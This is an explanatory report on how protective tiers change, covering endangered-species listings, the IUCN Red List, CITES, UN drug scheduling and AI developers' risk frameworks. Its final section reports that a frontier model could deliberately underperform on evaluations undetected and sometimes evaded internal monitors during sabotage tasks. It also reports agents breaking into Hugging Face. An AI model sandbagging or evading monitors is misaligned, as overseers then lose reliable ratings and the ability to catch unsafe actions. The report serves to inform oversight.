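Some recoveries go smoothly. The Oregon chub is a minnow that lives in ponds and side channels of the Willamette River. When the Service listed it as endangered in 1993, biologists knew of fewer than 1,000 fish in eight places. They moved chub into new ponds, many on private land whose owners had agreed to take part, and kept out the non-native fish that ate them. The Service reclassified the chub as threatened in 2010 and took it off the list in 2015. By then there were about 140,000 chub in some 80 places. It was the first fish to leave the list through recovery. The threats were local, the remedy cost little, and few people had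 reason to kill chub once protection ended.

A listing can also end without a finding that the species has recovered. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service listed two populations of the lesser prairie-chicken, a grassland bird, in 2022. In 2025, under a new administration, it told a Texas court that it had defined the populations incorrectly and asked the judge to cancel the listing. The judge did so, and the Service deleted both entries in February 2026.

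### The gray wolf

The Service has tried to loosen protection for gray wolves since 2003, and *SCI Applauds Executive Order* (2026), from the hunting group Safari Club International, stresses that it has done so under presidents of both parties. Most of the attempts have failed in court.

| Date | Move | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | The Service lists the wolf as endangered in the lower 48 states, and as threatened in Minnesota | Starting point for later disputes |
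| 2003 | Downgrade to threatened across much of the country | Courts cancel it in 2005 |
| 2007–2009 | Four removals in the Great Lakes and northern Rockies | None survives past 2010 |
| April 2011 | Congress orders removal in Idaho, Montana and parts of three other states, and bars court review | Still in force |
| December 2011 | Removal in the Great Lakes | A court cancels it in 2014 |
| 2012 | Removal in Wyoming | Canceled in 2014, restored on appeal in 2017 |
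| 2020 | Removal in the rest of the lower 48, except for the Mexican wolf | A court cancels it in 2022; on appeal |
| 2024 | The Service refuses to relist wolves in the West | A court cancels the refusal in 2025; on appeal |

The case for taking wolves off the list is based on their numbers. In 2002, wolves in the northern Rockies met their recovery target of 300 animals and 30 breeding pairs for three years. The Great Lakes states have more than 4,000 wolves. The Pacific Legal Foundation (2026), a property-rights group, points out that the Fish and Wildlife Service's own scientists found under President Biden that western wolves no longer qualify as endangered or threatened. To ranchers who lose cattle, the government seems to have promised to end the controls and then changed the requirements for ending them.

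Judges' objections mostly concern the phrase "a significant portion of its range", and they have seldom disputed the wolf counts. Wolves once lived across most of the country and now occupy a small part of it. In 2017 the D.C. Circuit held that the Service could not separate out the thriving Great Lakes population without considering what would happen to the remaining wolves and how much range the species had lost. The court that canceled the 2020 rule similarly criticized the Service for relying on two strong populations and saying little about threats to wolves elsewhere.

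Opponents of removal can also point to what happens afterward. In February 2021, weeks after the 2020 rule took effect, hunters in Wisconsin killed 218 wolves in under three days, though the state had allotted them only 119. The hunt did not threaten the region's population, because wolves breed fast enough to make up such losses. But the Service's case for removal had depended on state controls, and the hunt showed how quickly those controls can fail.

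The evidence for delisting wolves is strong in the Great Lakes and much weaker in places with few packs, such as California. A rule covering only the Great Lakes would fit the biology best, but the 2017 ruling makes such a rule difficult to write. More wolves or more data are therefore unlikely to settle the matter.

In 2026 opponents of the gray wolf's listing tried several routes. On August 4 Cory Booker, a Democratic senator, blocked a bill to remove the wolf by statute (Stevenson, 2026, *Senate Dem blocks Republican bill to delist gray wolf*). Later that month industry groups and nonprofits filed a removal petition (Cheuk, 2026, *Property rights group petitions FWS to strip protections for gray wolves*). On September 4 President Trump gave the Interior Secretary 90 days, until about December 3, to determine whether gray and Mexican wolves had met their recovery criteria and, if so, told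 him to begin removing them from the list or moving them to a lower tier (order quoted in CP24, 2026, *Trump again seeks to remove protections for wolves*).

The order's stated aim is to help ranchers, which the Act does not allow the Service to consider. Even if the species met the recovery criteria, the Service would still have to apply the five factors, publish a proposal and take comments.

The Ninth Circuit scheduled argument for October 13 in three wolf cases, including the appeals over the 2020 rule (Center for Biological Diversity, *9th Circuit to Hear Wolf Protections Arguments*, 2026). The outcome could decide whether the Service must reconsider protection across the West, according to *The future of wolf protections in the West* (Mott, 2026). For now, a wolf's tier depends on where it is, with no federal protection in Idaho, threatened status in Minnesota and endangered status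 in Wisconsin.

### Changing the rules instead of the species' tier

In November 2025 the two wildlife agencies also proposed to undo changes that the Biden administration had made to the listing rules in 2024. Holland & Hart expected a final version by the end of 2026. The proposal would delete the instruction to make listing decisions "without reference to possible economic or other impacts". The statute would still require decisions to be based "solely" on scientific and commercial data, so costs could not lawfully affect them, but officials could publish the costs alongside a decision.

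A second change, which could matter more, would have the agencies look only as far ahead as they can reasonably determine that both the threats and the species' responses are likely. Since "threatened" depends on the foreseeable future, a shorter horizon would make it harder for a species to enter that tier and easier to leave it, especially if the main danger is slow, such as climate change. The proposal would also drop recovery as a separate ground for removal. The agencies would then remove a species only if it is extinct, no longer meets either definition, or was never a valid species or population under the Act.

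The protections attached to a tier can also change. For decades a "blanket rule" gave threatened animals and plants under the Service's care the same protection as endangered ones unless the Service wrote a special rule. Beveridge & Diamond's *FWS Resurrects ESA Rules on Threatened Species Protections and Critical Habitat Exclusions* (2026) describes how the first Trump administration abolished the blanket rule, the Biden administration restored it in 2024, and the Service abolished it again for any species listed or reclassified as threatened after August 20, 2026. The Service now has to write protections for each of these species individually. It wrote such protections in July for the Hawaiian stilt and the razorback sucker, a fish, when it moved both from endangered to threatened.

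A special rule can also loosen protections without moving a species to a lower tier. Grizzly bears in the lower 48 states have been listed as threatened since 1975 and now number just over 2,000, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Trump Administration Proposes Rule to Allow More Killing of Grizzly Bears* (2026). In July 2026 the Service proposed a rule that would give states more control over the bears while keeping them listed as threatened. Dawson (2026) reported in *The Trump administration has a 'safety net'* that a senior official called the rule a "safety net" in case the attempt to remove the bears from the list fails.

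The broadest change affects both tiers and concerns what counts as "harm" to a listed animal, which the Act forbids. For decades the agencies included serious damage to the animal's habitat. They rescinded that definition effective September 14, 2026, and at least six lawsuits are challenging the decision. Unless a court restores the definition, a landowner may be able to clear without a permit the forest where an endangered bird nests, even though the bird's place on the list has not changed.

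## How do international lists decide that a danger has eased?

The IUCN Red List uses numerical criteria and a fixed waiting period before a species moves to a safer category. Under CITES and the UN drug treaties, governments decide by vote, and scientific advice informs the decision but does not always settle it. The US Endangered Species Act contains no figure for how many wolves are enough, so the gray wolf's tier has depended on how judges read a phrase in the law as much as on wolf numbers.

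### The Red List's numbers

Seven of the nine Red List categories form a scale, from Least Concern through Near Threatened, Vulnerable, Endangered, Critically Endangered and Extinct in the Wild to Extinct. The other two, Data Deficient and Not Evaluated, mean that nobody has been able to rate the risk or has tried to. Vulnerable, Endangered and Critically Endangered species together count as "threatened", and five criteria determine which species belong there. IUCN (2012) sets these limits for the two higher categories:

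| Criterion | What assessors measure | Critically Endangered | Endangered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Population decline over ten years or three generations, whichever is longer | At least 80 percent | At least 50 percent |
| B | Small range, with at least two of: fragmentation or few locations, continuing decline, extreme fluctuations | Under 100 square kilometers | Under 5,000 square kilometers |
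| C | Small population that is still shrinking | Under 250 mature individuals | Under 2,500 |
| D | Very small population | Under 50 mature individuals | Under 250 |
| E | Calculated probability of extinction | At least 50 percent within ten years or three generations | At least 20 percent within 20 years or five generations |

For Vulnerable, criterion A requires a decline of at least 30 percent. A species needs to meet only one criterion, and assessors give it the highest category that any criterion supports.

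The thresholds in criterion A rise to 50, 70 and 90 percent if the causes of the decline are reversible, understood and over. Born Free's figure of 90 percent for Critically Endangered applies only in that case.

IUCN concedes that its thresholds for population decline have no formal justification. Its *Red List Guidelines* (2025) explain the practical reasons for them. If the top threshold were much closer to 100 percent, a species might die out before it qualified. IUCN raised the bottom threshold from 20 to 30 percent so that assessors would be less likely to mistake ordinary fluctuations for declines.

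Researchers have also tested the criteria on past extinctions, according to *Three decades of classifying threatened species*. Using only data from before each extinction, assessors put the species that later died out in high-threat categories and their surviving relatives in low ones, although individual assessors often interpreted the same evidence differently. Another study found that the passenger pigeon would have qualified as threatened under the criteria long before it disappeared from the wild. These tests mostly cover declining species, so they provide less evidence on whether the criteria can be used to identify a lasting recovery.

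### A worked example

Suppose a bird has a generation length, meaning the average age of parents, of six years. Three generations take 18 years, which is longer than ten, so criterion A covers the last 18 years. In 2008 there were 20,000 mature birds, and the number fell by 600 a year to 9,200 in 2026. The decline is:

(20,000 − 9,200) ÷ 20,000 = 54 percent

The decline is between 50 and 80 percent, so the bird is Endangered. If biologists knew that a pesticide had caused the decline, that farmers had stopped using it, and that the damage was reversible, higher thresholds would apply and the same decline would make the bird only Vulnerable.

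If the decline stops in 2026 for unknown reasons, and the population stays at 9,200, the 18-year window still moves forward each year and drops one of the older, larger counts. By 2029 the window starts in 2011, when there were 18,200 birds, and the decline across it is 49.5 percent. The bird then no longer meets the threshold for Endangered, even though its population has not grown since 2026, because Criterion A measures how fast a population has been falling.

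### When a species may move

The bird can't become Vulnerable in 2029, however, because IUCN treats the two directions differently:

- An upgrade should happen "without delay".
- A downgrade may happen only when the species has met none of the higher category's criteria for five years or more.
- If the original classification was a mistake, assessors may correct it "without delay", but they should first check the species against all the criteria.

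The five years start in the year the species stopped meeting the criteria, according to the data, whatever the date of its last assessment. For the bird, that year is 2029, so it could become Vulnerable in 2034. If assessors cannot identify the year, they count from the year of the current assessment, so a poorly monitored species may wait longer than a well-monitored one that recovered at the same time.

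A species qualifies for a category by meeting any one of five criteria, and stays there until it meets none of them. A bird whose range has shrunk and broken up, for example, might still be Endangered under criterion B even if it no longer meets the others.

### Recovery or better data

Correcting a mistake doesn't require the five-year wait, so assessors have to distinguish a species that has recovered from one that was miscounted. IUCN calls the first a genuine change and the second a nongenuine change. A change is also nongenuine if it results from revised criteria, a misreading of the criteria, or a decision to split one species into two.

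The guidelines illustrate the difference with two imaginary species. Both had an estimated 150 mature individuals and now have 400, above the limit of 250 for Endangered under criterion D.

| | Growth in the known population | Overlooked individuals found later | True earlier total | Type of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species A | From 150 to 350 | 50 | 200 | Genuine |
| Species B | From 150 to 200 | 200 | 350 | Nongenuine |

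Species A was Endangered and crossed the threshold through population growth alone. Species B was listed as Endangered by mistake, because surveyors had missed more than half of its population. Under the transfer rules, Species B can move at once, while Species A must wait out its five years. The species that recovered waits longer because it was recently in danger and could be again.

One genuine change was the Mauritius kestrel's move from Critically Endangered in 1988 to Endangered in 1994, as its population grew from eight pairs to at least 56. IUCN uses genuine changes to calculate its Red List Index, which tracks the overall trend in extinction risk. If discoveries counted as recoveries, the index could improve even though nothing had changed in the wild.

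### "Precautionary but realistic"

Most counts of wild animals are uncertain, so assessors need a policy for handling doubt. IUCN distinguishes precautionary assessors, who list a species as threatened unless it is very unlikely to be, from evidentiary assessors, who do so only on strong evidence. It tells assessors to resist the evidentiary attitude and be "precautionary but realistic".

The guidelines recommend setting risk tolerance slightly below the midpoint of the scale, perhaps at 0.40 to 0.49. In practice, assessors work with a range of plausible figures, such as a 90 percent confidence interval, and choose the higher category if the range covers two. If the imaginary bird's population in 2026 was between 8,600 and 10,400, its decline was between 57 and 48 percent, and it would count as Endangered.

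IUCN also advises against worst-case reasoning, which the D.C. Circuit rejected in the lobster case. But IUCN still slightly favors protection, while the court told the agency simply to determine what was likely. This preference for protection should be the same for every species, regardless of its economic importance or the cost of saving it.

### The green turtle

In October 2025 IUCN moved the green turtle from Endangered to Least Concern, skipping two categories. *Green Turtle Recovery* (2026), a news item from CMS, the UN treaty body for migratory species, reported that no endangered marine turtle had moved to a non-threatened category before. IUCN's *Arctic seals threatened by climate change, birds decline globally* (2025) reported that the world population had grown about 28 percent since the 1970s. It credited efforts to protect nesting beaches, reduce the harvest of turtles and eggs,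 and fit fishing nets with devices that let turtles escape.

Least Concern requires only a low risk of extinction, not a return to former numbers, so a species can make such a large move after an increase of 28 percent. But the increase alone doesn't determine the result under criterion A, which looks at change over three generations. The blog post *Chelonia mydas* (Sciency Thoughts, 2025) gives the turtle's generation time as 45 years, which would take the comparison back to about 1890, long before the 1970s.

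Green turtles are still far scarcer than before European colonization. At Raine Island in Australia, their largest nesting site, the number of hatchlings has fallen for several years. Smithsonian Magazine's *After Decades of Decline, Some Good News Is Here* reported a warning that the species could easily decline again without continued protection.

IUCN assessors rate the turtle's risk with its present protections in place, whereas the Fish and Wildlife Service has to predict what will happen to an American species once federal protection ends. IUCN's approach is reasonable for a list that has no legal controls to remove, though donors and governments use it to decide where money goes. *Three decades of classifying threatened species* acknowledges that some downgrades have caused disputes because people saw them as harmful to continued conservation. IUCN's response is a separate rating,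 the Green Status of Species, which measures how far a species is from full recovery and how much it depends on conservation. A species of Least Concern can still be rated "depleted" on that scale.

### How a species leaves CITES Appendix I

A downgrade under CITES does loosen legal controls, and the conditions are stricter. A species belongs in Appendix I if trade affects or may affect it and it has a small population, a restricted range or a marked decline. Appendix II covers species that trade could endanger, as well as look-alikes that customs officers could not tell apart from listed species. CITES's *Resolution Conf. 9.24 (Rev. CoP16)* gives numbers only as examples. Its general guide to a marked historical decline is a fall to between 5 and 30 percent of the original level, depending on the species' biology.

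A species that no longer meets these tests does not automatically leave Appendix I. The resolution lists precautionary measures, and with an exception for certain ranching schemes, a transfer to Appendix II must also satisfy one of three conditions:

- There is no international demand for the species, and the move would not stimulate trade in other Appendix I species or make the rules on them harder to enforce.
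- Demand is likely, but the member governments are satisfied with how the countries where the species lives manage it and enforce the treaty.
- The proposal includes an export quota or another special measure, backed by effective enforcement.

Before a species in Appendix I can be delisted entirely, it must spend at least two intervals between conferences, or roughly four to six years, in Appendix II while governments monitor the effects of trade. If they have set an export quota for a limited period, the quota drops to zero when the period ends, which tightens the controls. When a temporary drug order lapses, by contrast, its controls end.

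The wait can be much longer than the minimum. The wood bison moved to Appendix II in 1997, and seven intervals had passed by the time Canada proposed removing it altogether, although the resolution required only two. The resolution sets no date by which a government must propose the next step. IWMC's *Table of Recommendations on Proposals* (2021), from a group that lobbies on wildlife trade, supported the removal because the herd was growing and monitoring had found no harm.

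Governments can also loosen controls for one population and one purpose. For example, they moved Namibia's white rhinos to Appendix II only for trade in live animals for conservation in the wild (UK government, *Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species of Wild Fauna and Flora*, 2024).

### The peregrine falcon at Samarkand

Pesticides nearly wiped out the peregrine falcon in the mid-20th century. It has since recovered, and the Red List rates it as Least Concern. At the CITES conference in Samarkand, Uzbekistan, in late 2025, Canada proposed moving it from Appendix I to Appendix II, which would have allowed commercial trade with permits.

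Kuwait, Britain and China agreed that the falcon no longer met the biological test, while Djibouti, the European Union and Argentina objected that the global data were too weak to justify a downgrade. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 3 December 2025* (2025) describes New Zealand's compromise, which added a zero export quota for wild-caught birds traded commercially. The proposal still failed in a secret ballot, with 61 votes for, 74 against and 7 abstentions. Abstentions don't count toward the two-thirds majority, so supporters needed 90 of the 135 votes and fell 29 short.

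The vote took place in a committee, and the full conference later reopened only two of the committee's listing decisions, neither of them on the falcon. In one of the two cases, Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported, Pakistan won enough support for a rejected proposal to tighten controls on guggul, a medicinal shrub, by adding it to Appendix II with an exemption for finished retail products. The zero quota had not won enough support to loosen controls on the falcon.

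The resolution allows a transfer out of Appendix I only if there are "sufficient data" to show that the species no longer qualifies, so the burden of proof fell on supporters of the downgrade, and opponents did not have to show that the falcon was in danger. BirdLife International, which assesses birds for the Red List, told delegates that some of the figures behind the 2021 rating were poor but that current data still pointed to Least Concern. Mongabay's *Peregrine falcons retain trade protections despite downlisting bid by Canada and US* (2025) reported that, before the conference, falcon scientists had attacked Canada's reliance on the rating.

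The data were probably good enough to rule out global extinction as a near-term danger, but they were less helpful for predicting the effects of trade. IFAW, an animal-welfare charity, accepted that the falcon population was increasing but argued that high demand justified keeping the ban on wild-caught birds. The zero quota addressed much of that concern, as long as inspectors could tell a wild-caught falcon from a captive-bred one.

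### The coca-leaf review

The UN drug treaties divide the work of scheduling between scientists and governments, much as US law divides it between HHS and the DEA. An expert committee of the World Health Organization (WHO) reviews a substance and recommends a schedule, and the Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a body of 53 governments, decides. FDA's *International Drug Scheduling* (2026) notes that the Commission need not follow the advice. Under the 1971 treaty, it can choose a different schedule from the one recommended. The 1961 treaty, however, lets the Commission move or remove a drug only in accordance with a WHO recommendation.

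Coca leaf is in Schedule I of the 1961 treaty. WHO experts had concluded in the early 1950s that chewing it was a form of addiction. People in the Andes chew the leaf or drink it as tea for energy and against altitude sickness. In 2023, Bolivia asked the WHO for a full review.

The committee found little evidence of serious harm from these customs. In a study of more than 1,300 people who reported ever chewing coca, 2.3 percent met the definition of dependence. No one had documented a fatal overdose from traditional use, although laboratory tests may not distinguish coca leaf from cocaine. The committee concluded that chewing coca and drinking coca tea did not appear to pose a particularly serious risk to public health, but noted that their long-term safety was not well documented.

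In 2025 the WHO Expert Committee on Drug Dependence recommended that coca leaf stay in Schedule I of the 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs. The treaty covers any substance that is "convertible" into a drug already in its first two schedules. Under WHO guidance, a substance is convertible if the process is easy and productive enough to be practical and profitable for an illegal manufacturer. By the committee's figures, a hectare of coca yields about 4.2 tons of fresh leaves a year, enough to make roughly five kilograms of cocaine hydrochloride. The committee also feared that looser controls would be especially risky while coca cultivation and cocaine production were rising.

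The Commission received the advice at its meeting of March 9–13, 2026. Without a WHO recommendation to loosen the controls, it had no basis for removing the leaf from Schedule I.

The convertibility test depends on what a trafficker can do with coca leaf, so no study of chewing or tea could have changed the result. WHO reviewers had given essentially the same reason in 1992. The argument from rising production does depend on evidence, but that evidence is ambiguous. World cocaine production grew by 34 percent in 2023, while the leaf was already in Schedule I. That could mean that weaker controls would make matters worse, or that existing controls achieve little.

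In the same round, the committee recommended adding N-desethyl etonitazene, a synthetic opioid, to Schedule I. It had no controlled studies of dependence on the drug in animals or people, and relied instead on the drug's resemblance to known opioids, laboratory studies of how it binds to opioid receptors, and at least three deaths. That was reasonable for a drug stronger than fentanyl with no known medical use, because a mistaken listing would do patients little harm. A mistake about coca would do more harm, because many people already use the leaf and it is culturally important to Indigenous communities.

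### Who pays for a slow downgrade

The International Association for Falconry regretted the vote in *CITES CoP*, which described the peregrine's return as one of the most notable conservation successes of recent times. The association's members would benefit from easier trade, but their complaint has some merit. Governments and landowners who pay for a recovery have less reason to pay for the next one if the restrictions never ease. Andean communities have a different complaint, that the drug treaty restricts their customary use of coca because other people make cocaine from it.

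One reason to ease protections slowly is that long-lived species can decline as fast as any others when people hunt them or destroy their habitat, but they recover much more slowly. If the green turtle's protections lapsed too soon, a few years of heavy hunting could undo decades of recovery. The woylie's collapse after its downgrade shows how quickly a population can fall, whatever the cause.

A mistaken downgrade is also harder to reverse under CITES than on the Red List. IUCN assessors can raise a species' category as soon as the evidence changes. Under CITES, returning a species to Appendix I takes another two-thirds vote, usually at a conference two or three years away. In a vote the size of the falcon's, 46 governments could block the return, and by then some of them might have exporters who depend on the trade. For some transfers, the resolution lets a committee recommend but not require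 that countries suspend trade with a government that breaks its quota.

Caution is therefore easier to defend for a slow-breeding animal in Appendix I than for the Red List, where a five-year wait mainly keeps categories from changing back and forth. The case for caution is less clear for the peregrine, because the zero quota would have limited the damage from a mistake. The refusal to ease its listing makes more sense as a judgment about enforcement than about the falcon's numbers.

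The argument about reversal has some force for coca too, since governments would struggle to shrink a crop that had expanded under looser rules. But while the falcon's supporters can try again with better data, Bolivia cannot meet the convertibility test by showing that coca tea is safe. It would have to persuade governments to amend the treaty, or the WHO to interpret "convertible" differently.

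## How do AI developers decide that a model has reached a higher risk tier?

AI developers rate a model by what a person could do with its help or what it could do unaided. Similarly, coca leaf stays in the strictest UN tier because traffickers can make cocaine from it, even though coca tea is mild. But no outside body votes on an AI model's rating, so a lot depends on the procedure the developer has written for itself.

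### OpenAI's two thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). OpenAI tracks an ability only if tests can measure it and it could plausibly lead to severe harm that is new and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe harm means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

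A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm. It reaches the Critical threshold if it creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a threat from start to finish with lab equipment and no human help |
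| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of practical flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems unaided, or carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Is worth as much as a strong mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | Fully automates AI research |

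OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. A Critical model also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. For all three Critical thresholds, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has worked out what safeguards and security would be adequate for a Critical model.

This version of the framework dates from April 15, 2025, and appears to be still in force. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to show how it meets Californian and European law, and said that the older framework remained the foundation. OpenAI had expected to update the older framework before any model became Critical, and Constantin reported in August 2026 that a revision was under way. However, the definition of Critical that OpenAI applied to the model Astra in September 2026 matches the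 2025 text, so the company seems to have rated Astra under that version.

### From test scores to a decision

OpenAI uses automated evaluations and "deep dives". Each automated evaluation has an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance as a sign that a model may have crossed the actual capability threshold. Deep dives take longer and can include expert attempts to misuse the model, laboratory studies and tests by outside firms. Testers are supposed to use a version of the model that rarely refuses and give it the best available tools, because an attacker would look for the same advantages. OpenAI still treats the result as a minimum estimate of what the model can do, since someone may later find a way to make it do more.

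A rating then goes through these steps:

1. Staff run the automated evaluations and put the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from across the company, reviews the report. It can find that the model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a deep dive.
3. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group reviews a second report on the safeguards and recommends whether to release the model.
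4. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision.
5. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

OpenAI's advisory group has much less power than HHS has over drug scheduling. HHS can stop the DEA from scheduling a substance, whereas OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can reject their advice or decide without them.

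No test score is enough by itself to decide whether a model has reached a higher risk tier, and low scores are more informative than high ones. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that some tests can help rule out that a model has crossed a threshold but cannot establish that it has. A model that fails written questions about laboratory mistakes probably can't guide a novice through making a pathogen. A model that answers them well might still be unable to, because the novice also needs equipment, materials and manual skill.

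### When the evidence is unclear

When a developer is unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold, it can require a positive finding and move the model up only if the evidence shows that the model has the dangerous ability. Or it can use a rule-out standard and treat the model as above the threshold unless the evidence shows that it is below.

Anthropic used a rule-out standard for Claude Opus 4, which it released on May 22, 2025. Its policy at the time defined "AI Safety Levels", each a set of safeguards that applied once a model crossed a capability threshold. The Level 3 threshold concerned models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but it could no longer rule it out, as it had for earlier models. The policy required Anthropic to treat such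 a model as if it had crossed the threshold, so the company applied the Level 3 safeguards. These include classifiers, which are separate programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers, along with limits on access and tighter security against theft of the model.

Level 3 was still provisional nine months later, because Anthropic could not establish whether the risk was high or low. Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but that those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. A large laboratory trial that it had supported gave ambiguous results. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

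OpenAI handled Astra's biology rating in much the same way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report it published with the model, gives the results of four tests for the High threshold. (All figures are percentages.)

| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31 | 55.8 | 63.1 |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 54 | 41.4 | 45.4 |
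| Hands-on knowledge that is rarely written down | 80 | 63.3 | 90.0 |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4 | 48.4 | 63.5 |

OpenAI counts a refusal as a correct answer because a model that declines to answer may still know the answer. On the third test, Astra fell well short of the threshold until OpenAI added the refusals. Three of Astra's four scores were then above the threshold, so OpenAI treated it as High "precautionarily" and said that laboratory studies might change that conclusion. It also suspected that two of those three tests had become too easy to tell strong models apart.

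Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, introduced in May 2024 and revised since, defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra protections. The company's early-warning tests have alert thresholds below those levels, so it can start preparing while it waits for stronger evidence that a model has reached one. In 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for one cybersecurity level without reaching the level itself.

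The three companies differ in how firmly they have committed to the rule-out standard. Anthropic's 2025 policy required it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, but leaves the rating to a "holistic judgment". The governance framework mentions the rule-out standard only as something OpenAI has applied in the past, "out of an abundance of caution". Neither document would therefore prevent OpenAI from requiring a positive finding before it moves its next model to a higher tier.

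### Astra, from doubt to a finding

On August 6, 2026, after a few days of testing, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra. It announced this the next day and imposed new controls without waiting for a firm rating. OpenAI moved testing into isolated environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and added encryption and other protection for its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It also began using automated monitors to check Astra's written reasoning during training and testing, so that staff could interrupt anything risky.

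The possible rating was only one reason OpenAI interrupted Astra's development. OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, because its agents had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI says it then held back some larger training runs for future versions of Astra while it raised its security requirements, and restarted the main run on August 28. It declared Astra Critical four days later.

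The automated tests behind that decision produced strong results, but some were suspect. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. OpenAI thought some of the flaws might have been in Astra's training data. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different one that it recalled from 2024. OpenAI then built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model, which OpenAI had rated High. Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

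Tests led by OpenAI's experts most closely matched the threshold's wording. The experts gave Astra a goal, source code, standard research tools and up to 64 copies of itself to share the work. They supervised for safety but could not offer ideas or steer the research. Astra broke out of a browser's protective sandbox after 29 hours, but the experts found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the public version's defenses. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the public version, and it succeeded in another 12 hours. In a hardened operating system, it went from an ordinary user account to full control within 12 hours.

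OpenAI released Astra on September 3 with different limits for different users. Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of prompts designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 percent for Sol. This comparison favors Astra because OpenAI generated the prompts with programs that had been tuned against older models. Accounts that look risky get a stricter version. Vetted security workers can apply for a program called Daybreak Blue, where Astra completes 92 percent of requests for a demonstration exploit, compared with 2.4 percent under the standard safeguards. A separate monitor checks for unauthorized actions by the model itself and can stop a task, although for some kinds of software access it can only send an alert.

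That monitor depends on reading the model's reasoning, and OpenAI reported that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes there. When instructed to, Astra could deliberately do badly on evaluations undetected, and it sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI stressed that it had seen this mostly when it told the model to evade monitoring. But the finding also makes future ratings less reliable, because a low score shows that a model is below a threshold only if the model was trying to do well.

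Outsiders cannot easily judge whether OpenAI complied with its stop rule. The framework's appendix lists security controls and examples of safeguards for High models but has no equivalent for Critical ones. The September announcement describes what OpenAI did for Astra, but not a general standard that the next Critical model would have to meet. OpenAI keeps private a fuller internal report that informed the advisory group's recommendation, partly because the report could help attackers. The company may well have settled on a standard by August 28, when it restarted the large training run, but if so, the public cannot compare that standard with what OpenAI did.

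### What outside testers found

The security firm Irregular worked with OpenAI to test Astra before its release. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, while Sol solved 34. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database, a browser's JavaScript engine and an up-to-date phone. But most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, neither model solved any of the seven in the top "Elite" group, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

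This seems to conflict with OpenAI's rating, since both routes to the Critical cyber threshold involve hardened targets. Irregular's browser test, for example, had the sandbox switched off, so the flaw Astra found there would not have been enough to take over an ordinary browser, but OpenAI's experts reported a complete attack on one. Differences in time, computing power and targets may explain the different results. A single success is enough to show that a model can do something, even if it fails in other tests, because those failures may only reflect the test conditions.

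The word "many" is a bigger difficulty because OpenAI, in its public account of the expert tests, identifies only a browser and an operating system. It withholds the product names to protect users who have not yet installed a fix. Those two results show that Astra could defeat strong defenses unaided, but OpenAI had to judge whether it could do the same to "many" systems. Its conclusion is plausible because much of the world's computing runs on a few browsers and operating systems.

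More evidence came from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, describes a test on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network, where the designers had deliberately left a route open. Zero Energy has stronger security and no such route. According to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the technical study behind the announcement, the network's design had also been through a security review. Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke in on every completed run, while Sol never did.

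AISI concluded that the result supports the Critical rating for both models. The result is mainly relevant to the second route to that rating, in which a model is given a general goal and carries out a novel attack on a hardened target. OpenAI's own tests are more relevant to the first route. AISI's test also distinguished a model that OpenAI had rated High from the two it rated Critical, as a useful test of that threshold should.

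The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that nobody was defending the network, that a setup error gave the model a head start, and that AISI had switched the safeguards off. The first two points matter more, because a capability tier is meant to reflect what the model can do without safeguards. Still, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, so the result did not depend on one lucky run. The fastest attempt took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

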